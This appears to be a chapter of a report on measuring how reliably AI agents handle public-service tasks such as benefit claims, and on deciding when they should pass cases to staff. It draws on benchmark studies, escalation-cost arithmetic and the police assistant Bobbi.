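The measure *pass^k* distinguishes agent A from agent B. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts, averaged over the tasks. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, so its pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Agent B always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails the tenth, so its pass^4 is 90%. With eight attempts, A's score falls to about 43%, while B's stays at 90%.

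If all ten kinds of claim are equally common, the average claimant has the same chance of success with either agent, but the department can prevent B's errors more easily. It can send everyone without a fixed address to a member of staff, and B will handle the other nine kinds of claim correctly. With A, sending any one kind of claim to staff removes only a tenth of the errors, so staff would have to check every claim to catch them all. A will also treat two people in identical circumstances differently, which is hard to justify to the one who lost out. However, until somebody notices the pattern in B's errors, it will fail every claimant without a fixed address.

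Benchmark results often use a similar-looking measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With four attempts, A scores over 99.9% and B scores 90%, so the ranking is reversed. Pass@k makes sense for a programmer who can generate four solutions and keep the one that works, but not for a claimant, who can't submit four claims and keep the best.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and calculates C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The result is the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, if a task succeeds in four runs out of five, there are ten groups of three runs, and four contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the 80% success rate instead would give 51%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

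A handful of runs can easily mislead. Agent A would complete five runs without a failure on about 59% of tasks (0.9⁵), and its results on those tasks would look the same as B's on the nine it never fails. Even an agent that succeeds only 55% of the time would complete five runs without a failure on about one task in twenty. To be reasonably sure that an agent succeeds at a task at least 99% of the time, a department needs to see about 300 successes in a row. This is feasible if software can check the results, but expensive if an official has to read each one.

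### How often agents repeat a success

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used tasks from the OSWorld benchmark to test agents that operate ordinary desktop software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. One agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of the tasks, but succeeded in all ten on only about 36%. On about 42% of the tasks, then, the result varied from one attempt to the next. A single successful demonstration by a supplier therefore does not show that an agent can be trusted with a task.

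The researchers also ran three stronger models three times on each task. They then repeated the test with clearer instructions, and again with a simulated user who explained what had gone wrong and let the agent retry up to five times.

| Model | Average success | Success in all three runs | All three, clearer instructions | All three, feedback and retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
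| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 38.2% | 63.4% |

If these agents failed evenly across tasks, as agent A does, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all three runs on about 19% of tasks (0.576³) and Claude on about 35%. The actual figures are much higher, so real agents lie between A and B, and closer to B. A department can therefore use repeated testing to identify many of the tasks an agent tends to fail.

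One possible cause of the variation is chance, since a language model normally picks each word partly at random. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues switched this randomness off for three smaller models. The share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs rose for two of them, from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but fell for the third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. All three models still succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a department can't make an agent repeatable just by changing this setting. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude's figure from 61.2% to 55.7%, while the changes for GPT-5 and Kimi were too small to rule out chance.

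Vague instructions were a bigger problem, as the table shows. Feedback also helped more than extra attempts alone, since retries without an explanation brought GPT-5 to only 55.7% and Kimi to 49.6%. But the researchers used the marking script to help write the clearer instructions, and the simulated user also had information about how the software would mark the task. The warehouse worker who types "can you sort out my benefits?" doesn't know what a correct claim looks like, and she may not be able to retry once the assistant has submitted the wrong one. The gains are probably close to the most that clarifying questions could achieve for her.

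Giving an agent a plan based on its own earlier runs had mixed results. After two rounds, GPT-5's score rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, but Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. The software that wrote the plans had information on which earlier runs had succeeded. In a live service, that information often won't be available until a claimant complains.

### Consistency and robustness

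Repeated success is only part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions drawn from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability is the ability to recognise likely failures, and safety concerns how much harm failures do. The paper defines twelve measures across these dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

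Their main measure of consistency starts from p, the share of runs in which a task succeeds:

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, because the measure is designed to exclude ability. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0. Agent A therefore scores 0.64 and agent B scores 1. With only five runs per task, scores are somewhat too high, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average about 0.2 instead of 0. The researchers corrected a mistake in this calculation after an earlier preprint, so older figures for outcome consistency may be wrong.

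Three further measures compare the kinds of action an agent takes from run to run, their order, and the time and money it uses. The order matters to an official who has to work out what happened to a claim. If the agent checks the claimant's savings first on Monday and last on Tuesday, the official can't rely on one standard sequence when looking for a mistake.

The researchers measure robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its normal success rate, and cap the result at 1. If an agent normally succeeds on 80% of tasks, but on only 72% when users phrase the same requests differently, its robustness to rewording is 0.9. They calculate the same ratio for technical faults, such as a database that doesn't respond, and for changes of format, such as a date written as Jan 15, 2025 instead of 2025-01-15.

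### Calibration and discrimination

An agent that can tell when it is likely to be wrong could ask for help in those cases. This ability depends on two separate properties. *Calibration* is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, and *discrimination* is how well its confidence separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. The next section discusses how a service might use this ability to decide when to pass a case to staff.

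To measure calibration, a tester sorts the cases into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |success rate − average confidence|

Here n is the number of cases in a group, N is the total number of cases, and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give about 0.5. A third measure, the *Brier score*, combines the two properties. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

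Suppose agent B handles one claim of each of the ten kinds and reports 90% confidence every time. It gets nine right, so its calibration is a perfect 1, but its confidence figures don't distinguish the wrong claim from the others. Now suppose it reports 95% for the nine it gets right and 40% for the one it gets wrong. Its calibration falls to about 0.92, because it was slightly too cautious about the nine and too confident about the tenth. But its discrimination is now perfect, so a member of staff who checked only the low-confidence claim would find the error. The Brier score rises from 0.91 to 0.98, which correctly reflects that the second set of figures is more useful.

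Confidence that a supplier advertises as "well-calibrated" may therefore not help staff find mistakes. A weakness of the Brier score is that it also rises when an agent succeeds more often. An agent that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence scores 0.76, while one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.91, although neither agent's confidence distinguishes its failures from its successes. The researchers use the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability, so any improvement in it may come partly from higher accuracy.

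### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score depends on how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the results are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts. Suppose an agent handles 100 claims and breaks a rule in four of them, three times with low severity and once with high. The average severity across those four claims is about 0.44, and the safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.44, or about 0.98.

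The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst harm comes from rare events, which an average hides. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99, which could raise its overall score if safety were included. They recommend treating safety as a separate condition that an agent must meet regardless of its other scores.

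This is right, but the safety score has the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent that makes one catastrophic error in 100 claims scores 0.99, the same as an agent that makes four trivial errors (1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99). A department should ask for the number of violations at each level of severity, and set those levels itself. The study gives half weight to most errors in the severity range that includes exposing someone's personal data, which seems lenient for an agency that holds medical and financial records.

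### What the Princeton tests found

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The other benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench, which simulates customer service. A language model plays a customer who wants, for instance, to change or cancel a booking, and the agent has to look up and change records while following the airline's rules. Software then checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. The airline tasks are much closer to the work of a benefits service than GAIA's are, although the simulated customers have a definite goal and people who have just lost a job often don't.

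Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the answer key, so the study used only the 26 that had passed verification. Accuracy was much higher on these 26 tasks than on the original set, and calibration was better too. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. A department that writes its own test cases could easily make the same mistakes, and should have a second official check the answers.

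Each agent attempted every task five times, with randomness set to zero where possible. The researchers then reworded each request in five ways that imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. They also injected faults such as timeouts and server errors, and changed the format of data and tools. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the records of the agents' actions for broken rules.

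Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, with agents often failing to repeat a task they could solve. Agents mostly chose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to approach a task. A department that buys a larger model for its higher average accuracy may therefore get less consistent results.

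Rewording requests caused more problems than technical faults did. Most of the leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench's customer service tasks, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent has fewer ways to go wrong in customer service, while misreading a research question can lead it to run a completely different search. If so, a benefits assistant with a small set of tool calls should handle rewording better than a general assistant. Rewording also matters for equal treatment, since people who write in fragments have the same entitlement as those who write full sentences.

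The good results on faults offer limited reassurance. The test software triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but the published outline of its code includes up to three automatic retries, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70% in turn. If the code ran as published, only about 2% of calls reached the agent as a failure (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). A government system that is down for an afternoon would be a much harder test.

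Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, which tests customer service, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. But all the agents were still severely overconfident on τ-bench, and the newer Claude models had improved only modestly there. For most models, keeping only the high-confidence cases did no better than keeping cases at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better than that, but they had only a modest ability to pick out their failures. A service that used an agent's own confidence to decide which claims staff should see would have missed many of the errors.

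The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The rules covered unauthorised changes, identity checks, correct amounts, and customers who try to talk the agent out of a policy. Wrong amounts, such as an incorrect refund or charge, were the most common violation across all the models. This is a problem for using agents in benefits, where almost every claim involves an amount. Ordinary software can calculate an entitlement from fixed rules without such errors, so a department could have the agent collect the figures and the software do the calculation.

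### How far to trust the results

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 tasks are so few that each is worth almost four percentage points. The researchers also used only one *scaffold* (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) per benchmark, and a different one might have made the same model more or less reliable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since these tests. The slow improvement over two years is a reason to test those models for reliability as well as accuracy, but we can't predict from it how they would score.

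The safety results depend on GPT-4o, which is older than nearly all the models it judged. It may have missed violations that a person would notice, or flagged harmless behaviour, and the study had no human-validated measure of safety to check it against. The fall in violations is probably real, because the same judge applied the same rules to every model, but the absolute numbers are less reliable.

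The researchers add that turning down the randomness may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use. The effect may go either way, since one of the three models in the computer-use experiments became less reliable without randomness.

A more basic objection is that reliability doesn't need separate measures, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current models are nowhere near perfect, and they expect this to remain true because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. As long as agents still fail, two with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do.

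The first part of the reply is convincing, but the second doesn't help a department much. A new benchmark doesn't make changing an address any harder, and agents may well come close to perfect on routine tasks like that. The mathematics also supports the objection. An agent with 90% average accuracy can't score below 0.64 on outcome consistency, and at 99% the minimum is 0.96, so the measure adds less as accuracy rises. But this holds only under the conditions of the test. High accuracy on neatly written requests doesn't guarantee high accuracy on messy ones, and it doesn't limit the damage from the remaining failures. At 99% accuracy, a service with a million claims a year would still get 10,000 of them wrong, and payments to the wrong account would do far more harm than misspelt street names.

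An agent needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who reviews its output, but is unacceptable when nobody does. They suggest that organisations require an agent to meet minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves from a pilot to full use. The same agent might be good enough to draft the warehouse worker's claim for her to check, but not to submit it. Even then, the experiments on confirmation screens suggest that she would miss some of its mistakes.

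### Whether existing benchmarks suit public services

Neither GAIA nor τ-bench contains a benefit claim, and a department will find very few benchmarks that match its work better. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed the published benchmarks for agents against six criteria derived from seven established theories about public administration, automation and the adoption of technology. Under these criteria, a benchmark's tasks should be realistic, form a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and either occur in the public sector or be subject to the same requirements. The benchmark should also report overall performance, cost and fairness, meaning whether results differ between groups of people.

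The researchers searched a large preprint archive and the proceedings of the main machine learning conferences and found 1,312 papers about language models, benchmarks and agents. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then labelled them. To check the model, the researchers labelled 54 papers themselves, with two people to each paper, and revised the definitions and instructions over three rounds.

Screening left 640 papers, of which 518 tested agents. Of these, 308 used realistic tasks, and 94 also treated those tasks as a process. Only eight of the 94 dealt with the public sector, and none reported both cost and fairness. The public-sector benchmarks that Rystrøm and colleagues name cover courts, climate finance, logistics and security, but not helping a member of the public with a claim.

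The count of zero is more reliable than the count of eight. The language model agreed poorly with the human labellers about which benchmarks were process-based, scoring 29% on a scale where 0% is chance agreement and 100% is perfect agreement. It accepted more benchmarks than they did on that criterion and on realism, which would make the counts too high. But it classed only 15% of the sampled papers as public sector, compared with 24% for the humans, so it may have missed a few relevant benchmarks. These errors hardly affect the final count of zero, because only one of all 518 agent benchmarks reported both cost and fairness, and the model and the humans agreed well on those two criteria.

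Rystrøm and colleagues set this demanding standard without considering how much effort such a benchmark would take or whether anyone could build it. A benchmark that misses one criterion can still be useful, as τ-bench is for learning how agents handle rules and amounts. Fairness is the most worrying omission, since only 1.9% of the agent benchmarks reported it. One that did, MAPS, compares agents' performance across 11 languages. A benefits agency would need at least that comparison before offering an assistant to people who don't speak English well.

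The criteria also leave out robustness. Rystrøm and colleagues consider it important but could not give specific guidance because existing papers define it in so many ways. A benchmark could therefore meet all six criteria after running each task only once, and a department that relied on it wouldn't know whether its agent behaves like A or like B.

Departments are well placed to build the missing tests themselves. In traditional engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The Princeton researchers do not apply this definition to agents, because a general agent could be given any request on any website, and nobody has agreed what counts as a failure. A benefits assistant with a few permitted tool calls is a much narrower system. The department knows which claims people make and how often, and its officials have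 already decided thousands of them. It could remove the names from a sample of past claims, run each one many times in a copy of its system, and compare the results with the correct decisions. It could make this comparison separately for people with no fixed address and people with limited English. Officials would first have to check the past decisions for mistakes, as the 24 faulty airline tasks show.

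## Deciding when to pass a case to a person

The assistant's errors are rarely confined to one group of claimants that a department can send to staff in advance, so the service also needs a way to decide during each conversation whether to pass the case to a person. A *missed escalation* is a case that the assistant kept but should have passed to a person. An *unneeded escalation* is a case that it passed to a person but would have handled correctly. Sending more cases to staff prevents missed escalations but creates unneeded ones, which cost money and lengthen the queue for everyone else.

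### The escalation threshold

Comparing the expected cost of each choice gives a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the assistant is right, q the error rate of staff, c the cost of having staff handle the case, and L the loss from an error. If the assistant keeps the case, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If staff take it, the cost is c plus an expected loss of qL, because staff make mistakes too. Passing the case on is cheaper when (1 − p)L is greater than c + qL. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

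escalate when 1 − p > q + c/L

Suppose staff get 2% of cases wrong and handling a case costs £8. If £40 is at stake, the assistant should pass the case on only when its own risk of error is above 22% (2% + 8/40). If £4,000 is at stake, the threshold falls to 2.2%. An assistant that is right 90% of the time should therefore keep the £40 case and pass on the £4,000 one, so a single confidence threshold can't be right for a whole service. If less than about £8 is at stake, staff time costs more than any error it could prevent. However large the loss, the threshold never drops below 2%, because below that staff would be more likely than the assistant to get the case wrong.

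*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same rule for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one. The algebra is sound, but a department will struggle to find the right numbers for it.

### Where the rule breaks down

The Princeton researchers found agents severely overconfident on customer service tasks, so using an assistant's own confidence to estimate p can lead it to keep cases that should go to staff. Suppose £400 is at stake, which puts the threshold at 4%. An assistant that reports 97% confidence implies a 3% chance of error, so it keeps the case. If it is really right only 90% of the time, the expected loss is £40, compared with £16 for handing the case to staff. Shaikh proves that, at the break-even threshold, the average extra cost can't exceed L multiplied by the average error in the estimate of p. Here the limit is £28 (7% of £400), and the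 actual extra cost is £24. Shaikh concludes that improving the estimate matters more than refining the rule.

L varies from person to person. A £100 payment that arrives two weeks late is a nuisance to someone with savings, but the warehouse worker with no money left for food could lose her home. The assistant often lacks the information to tell them apart. L also falls mostly on the claimant, and c on the department. A department that counted only its own costs would set L far too low and escalate almost nothing. Some losses, such as an injury, have no sensible price, which is one reason services use fixed rules for danger.

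The staff error rate is also uncertain, because the cases an assistant passes on are harder than average and staff may well get more of them wrong. In Shaikh's test with two programming models, the larger one solved 80.9% of all tasks, but only 55.7% of those that the smaller one had failed. If staff get 10% of the difficult cases wrong, the threshold for a £4,000 case rises from 2.2% to 10.2%. A higher error rate would be a good reason to send such cases to more experienced staff, but a poor reason to leave them with the assistant.

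Finally, waiting can itself cause a loss. If w is the cost of the wait, the rule becomes:

escalate when 1 − p > q + (c + w)/L

Suppose the warehouse worker loses £14 for every day her claim is late, and staff will call her back in three days. The wait costs her £42, which raises the threshold for a £400 error from 4% to 14.5%. The department could remove most of this cost by treating the day she first asked as the date of her claim. When a fraud is still under way, a wait of minutes can cost far more than the staff time.

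### Selective prediction, learning to defer and sequential methods

Researchers have worked on this decision for decades. In *selective prediction*, a system declines to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among the answers it gives, but leaves more questions unanswered. The method does not account for who handles the unanswered questions or how well they handle them.

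*Learning to defer* takes account of how accurate staff are by training the model and the rule for passing cases on together. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time on both housing and tax, while staff are right 98% of the time on housing but only 75% on tax. Selective prediction treats the two topics alike, but learning to defer sends the housing questions to staff and keeps the tax questions. A department needs records of how its staff decided the same kinds of case to train such a system, and those records go out of date when experienced staff leave or the rules change.

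Both methods normally decide once per case, while sequential methods decide repeatedly as the work proceeds. In Shaikh's version, a small model writes its answer piece by piece, and after each piece, software updates its estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be correct. The estimate is based partly on how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next words. If it falls below a threshold, a larger model receives the partial answer as text and takes over.

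It can be better to wait before passing a case on, because the next piece of evidence may settle the matter. In Shaikh's simulation, the larger model is right 90% of the time. The best policy passes a task on early only if the chance of success has fallen to between 2% and 8%. At the last step, when no more evidence can arrive, it passes on anything below 75%. For an agentic assistant, the equivalent is the moment before it submits a form, so the strictest check belongs there. This holds only if the earlier steps do no harm, so it would suit an assistant that saves drafts but not one that changes an address along the way.

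Shaikh also tried a simpler version, with a fixed threshold, on 257 short programming tasks. The small model alone solved 62.3% of them. When it could pass tasks on, the pair solved 74.7%. It passed on 37% of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through. Letting the small model finish before deciding whether to pass a task on gave a similar result but generated about 43% more text. This was one run with one pair of models, and it didn't test the changing thresholds from the simulation.

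Shaikh calls this escalation, but the case goes to a stronger model, not to a person. The same is true of the "cascades" and "routers" that companies use to save money on large models. A larger model has no queue and costs very little, but it has no more legal authority than the small one and can't send anyone to visit a user. When a supplier advertises that its assistant escalates difficult cases, a department should ask whether they go to a person or to another model.

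There is less evidence on systems that pass work to people. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, added a second agent that calls in a person when it detects repeated actions, complex tasks or long delays. The success rate rose from 75.8% to 83.6%. But only three of the 517 monitored runs ended with a person taking over, and only one of those three succeeded, so handovers can't explain the gain. The average run lasted about a tenth of a millisecond, far too short for a language model to do anything, so the runs were presumably simulated.

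*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service system that is already in use. Its language model can answer, ask a clarifying question or pass the user to a person, while ordinary code limits the number of questions and enforces the rules on when a person must take over. The basic escalation rule leaves out clarifying questions, although one question about the warehouse worker's savings could raise p without an official having to call. Reviewers judged 89.5% of the new system's conversations correct, against 79.0% for an older system. But the evaluation focused on whether the system found the right answer, so it is weak evidence that the right people reached staff.

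### What should trigger an escalation

Because p is so hard to estimate, services also rely on specific triggers.

The simplest way to decide is with a topic rule. Bobbi, the police assistant, deals with non-emergency questions and can't take crime reports, according to Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* (2025). Officials can read such a rule and check that the assistant follows it. But the rule depends on what the conversation appears to be about, and a complaint about noise next door may turn out to involve violence. Tom Kempster, digital director at Thames Valley Police, made this point when he said that "any channel that the police open could potentially be an emergency" (quoted in Willing, *Thames Valley Police’s Bobbi AI Agent Powered by Salesforce Agentforce*, 2026). Topic rules can also be too broad, as the Which? writer may have found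 when GOV.UK Chat refused to discuss inheritance tax.

A new system for 101, the police non-emergency number, decides by topic which calls should not reach the police. An AI model compares the caller's reason with a list and redirects matters such as fly-tipping to the responsible body. The Home Office's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* describes several safeguards. Callers must accept or reject the system's understanding of why they called, and the system asks extra safeguarding questions when a category is broad. Calls go to the police if there is any doubt, and callers can always ask for a handler.

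The Home Office claims that these safeguards ensure nobody who needs the police is ever diverted by accident. That seems hard to guarantee when the safeguards depend on what the caller says. People have disguised emergency calls as pizza orders because an abuser was listening, and such a call could be mistaken for a complaint about a late pizza, which the Home Office describes as ridiculous. Ellen Lefley of the law reform group JUSTICE sees benefits in police use of AI but told LBC that she would not write the police "a blank cheque" (*More police calls to be answered by AI chatbots*).

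Passing a case to staff when the assistant has low confidence catches some garbled questions and unusual situations, but it is a weak trigger on its own because the most harmful errors are often confident ones. If the assistant relies on an outdated page, or takes "benefits" to mean only Universal Credit, it has no sign in its own reasoning that anything is wrong. Even the purpose-built confidence estimate in Shaikh's programming test scored a success above a failure in only 76% of pairs, and it did no better than guessing at the start of an answer. Confidence also doesn't reflect the stakes. If an assistant is 95% sure about both a bin collection and a £4,000 claim, only the claim should go to staff.

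A service that uses confidence to decide which cases to pass to a person may also seem to improve as it gets worse, if managers look only at the number of escalations. Shaikh's simulation included failures that produced the same signals as successes. When these made up 30% of all failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, while the share of cases passed on dropped from 47% to 37%.

Conflicting sources are a better sign of trouble, because they don't depend on how sure the model is. Software can compare two official pages, or check a claimant's answers against payroll data. Checking for conflicts misses errors that all the sources share, and conflicts that the search never finds. America.gov's chatbot, for instance, missed the court order on hepatitis B. These checks also produce false alarms when two pages word the same rule differently.

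Lack of authority is the easiest trigger to enforce. If the law reserves a decision for an official, the department can withhold the tool call that would make it. This stops the assistant from ruling on whether the warehouse worker had good reason to resign, but its answers can still settle a matter in practice. If she asks about backdating and the assistant correctly replies that officials allow it only in limited circumstances, she may give up on a request that an official would have granted.

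Passing a case to a person after repeated failures helps users who are stuck. This rule would have sent the Which? writer to a person after her second or third attempt. It misses people who leave after one bad answer, and people who believe a wrong answer and so have no reason to ask again.

Repeated requests are also hard to count. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a policy that requires escalation once a user has raised the same unresolved request three times, but a message doesn't count if it adds something that changes the situation. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants a refund for a blender that never arrived. He asks again after he checks the tracking and finds that somebody signed for it, and a third time after checking with his neighbours. Under the policy, his second message doesn't count because the tracking information changed the situation, so the agent is right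 to keep the case, even though he has asked for his money three times and still has no decision.

Signs of distress or danger matter most, because someone could die if the assistant misses them. Salesforce's *Agentic case handling speeds nonemergency response for Thames Valley Police* explains how Bobbi, which runs on the company's software, looks for them. It checks every message for keywords and for less direct signs of vulnerability. If it finds any, it opens a case, marks it with a yellow warning for staff and offers the person a live chat with a trained operator. In one case, a 16-year-old boy who couldn't safely make a phone call typed that his father was making threats at home, and an operator sent officers.

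According to Salesforce's *“Bobbi” Six Months On*, Bobbi has identified at least one serious offence every day since its launch, and about two cases a day of violence against women and girls. These cases show that the trigger is worth having, but they don't show how many Bobbi misses. Someone who writes "things are a bit tense at home" may be in as much danger as someone who mentions a knife. Rob Brind, a police superintendent, told the event Willing covered that some victims of sexual offences and domestic abuse want to "test the water" before they talk to anyone. An immediate transfer could scare them off. It is therefore better to offer an operator and alert staff than to force a transfer.

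A plain request for a person should always work, because it gives people a way out that doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement. This helps people who know that the assistant is failing them, but not the warehouse worker if she never hears about Jobseeker's Allowance. Some people will also ask for a person out of habit, but the unneeded escalations this creates seem acceptable.

Using all seven triggers together catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. If each trigger wrongly fired in 3% of routine conversations, independently of the others, about 19% of routine conversations would go to staff (1 − 0.97⁷). A department should measure each trigger separately and tighten any that send staff many cases, few of which need a person.

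### Testing whether the right cases reach staff

To test escalation, people label each conversation in a set by whether a person should have taken over, and the tester compares the labels with what the assistant did. Mazza and Levi, who work for the AI company Plurai, published such a test with 286 customer support conversations. The assistant correctly passed the user to a person in 74 of them and correctly kept the case in 73. It failed to escalate when it should have in 69 and escalated unnecessarily in 70.

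The models in this test judge whether an agent followed the policy on requests raised three times, but they do so after the conversation has finished rather than deciding during a live one. The researchers gave some models the whole policy at once. They also tried their own method, SCOPE, in which a strong model turns the policy into a short program of narrower questions. In one program for escalation, the first question is whether the user raised the same request three times, and the second is whether the last reply connected the user to a person. Ordinary code then compares the two answers.

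| Model | Accuracy with the whole policy | Accuracy with a SCOPE program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 78% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5, with high reasoning | 89% | not tested |

When given the whole policy, the smallest model did little better than the 51% it would have scored by judging every conversation correct. The program brought cheap models up to the level of expensive ones, which suggests that a department should break its escalation policy into simple questions. The researchers were testing their own method on their own benchmark, but a rival method, AFlow, also reached between 86% and 92% with the three smaller OpenAI and Google models. Newer models may do better. The test covers only repeated failure, so a model that counts requests accurately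 may still miss other reasons to pass a case to a person, such as a frightened teenager.

The published accuracy also combines missed and unneeded escalations, and the test contains roughly equal numbers of cases that do and don't need a member of staff. Real conversations are less balanced. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 people need a member of staff, and an assistant is right 89% of the time for both groups. It misses five or six of the 50 and passes on about 105 of the other 950, so around 70% of the cases that reach staff don't need them. At £8 each, the unneeded escalations cost about £840. If every missed escalation led to a £4,000 loss, the total loss would be about £22,000. A department should ask for the two error rates separately and weigh them by what each mistake costs.

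It is also hard to decide what counts as reaching a person. Mazza and Levi's written policy requires only that the agent's last reply connects the user with a human. One of the programs that SCOPE generated from this policy accepts a live transfer, a support ticket for a specialist or a promise that someone will be in touch, but not a phone number, an email address or a link to a general help page. Software generated this list, so it is one interpretation of the policy and not the researchers' own definition.

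Excluding phone numbers is sensible, since the user still has to make the call and may find that nobody answers. But a promise that staff will get in touch is no better if they don't. A test based only on the conversation can't detect whether they did, so a live service should count an escalation as complete only when a member of staff has replied.

Once a service is running, staff see the unneeded escalations, but they can find missed ones only by reading conversations the assistant did not pass on. Even if officials read 300 of these at random and find no missed escalation, a service with 100 such conversations a day could still be missing one person every day. Officials should therefore read extra conversations on the topics where a missed escalation would do the most harm.

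### The containment rate

Suppliers usually publish a figure that is much easier to produce, the *containment rate*, which is the share of contacts that end without reaching a member of staff. Salesforce's *UK Police Forces Transform Citizen Support with ‘Bobbi’, an AI Agent* (2025) reported that more than 600 people used Bobbi in its first week, and that it resolved 82% of queries without escalating them to an officer. Kendall Collins, a Salesforce executive, repeated the figure in an article for the World Economic Forum, *The new era of public sector service is about building trust*.

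The containment rate is the share of users who never reach staff, whether or not their query is resolved. Suppose 100 people use an assistant and 18 reach staff. Of the other 82, perhaps 60 get what they need, ten leave with a wrong answer, seven give up and five ring 101 instead. The rate is 82%, the same as if the assistant had resolved all 82 cases. Passing a case to staff lowers the rate even when it is the right decision, so an operator could raise it by hiding the button for reaching a person. If 30% of users need a member of staff, a rate above 70% means that some of them didn't reach one.

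The figures for Bobbi also vary widely. The 2025 announcement's subheading gives "up to 90%", and Salesforce's customer story puts the share that Bobbi resolves independently at 75%. After six months, Salesforce reported that about 45% of contacts were "fully automated", with the rest going to other channels. The figures cover different periods and may count different things, so they don't show that Bobbi got worse. For example, a person Bobbi directs to an online crime report might count as resolved in one figure and as routed elsewhere in another.

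The number of contacts is no clearer. Salesforce reports 200 conversations a day, which would be 73,000 a year, but also the equivalent of 14,000 contacts a year. In October 2026, nearly a year after the launch, Isle of Wight Radio's *Police AI Assistant Shortlisted For National Innovation Award* (2026) put the total at more than 10,000 enquiries, though that figure may cover only one of the two forces.

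Operators still have good reasons to track containment. Software can calculate it every day without anyone marking answers, and managers can use it to plan shifts. It also reflects real pressure on phone lines. According to Salesforce's customer story, the two forces received over 800,000 calls a year on 101. Nearly half concerned unresolved issues, including many requests for an update on a case, and average waits could exceed 24 minutes at busy times. Each routine question that Bobbi answers correctly frees staff to help another caller. In the escalation rule, c should therefore include both the £8 of staff time and the delay that an unneeded escalation causes for other callers.

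The forces also argue that they are not simply cutting costs. In Willing's report, Brind said the aim is to put the time saved into cases where victims need a person. Salesforce estimates that Bobbi frees 3,266 hours a year, or about 14 minutes for each of the 14,000 contacts. But the company reports that Bobbi also reaches people who would never have rung 101, and answering them saves no staff time. It also estimates that cutting waits to four minutes without Bobbi would have required 33 more staff at a total of £8 million a year, which is puzzling because that is about £240,000 each.

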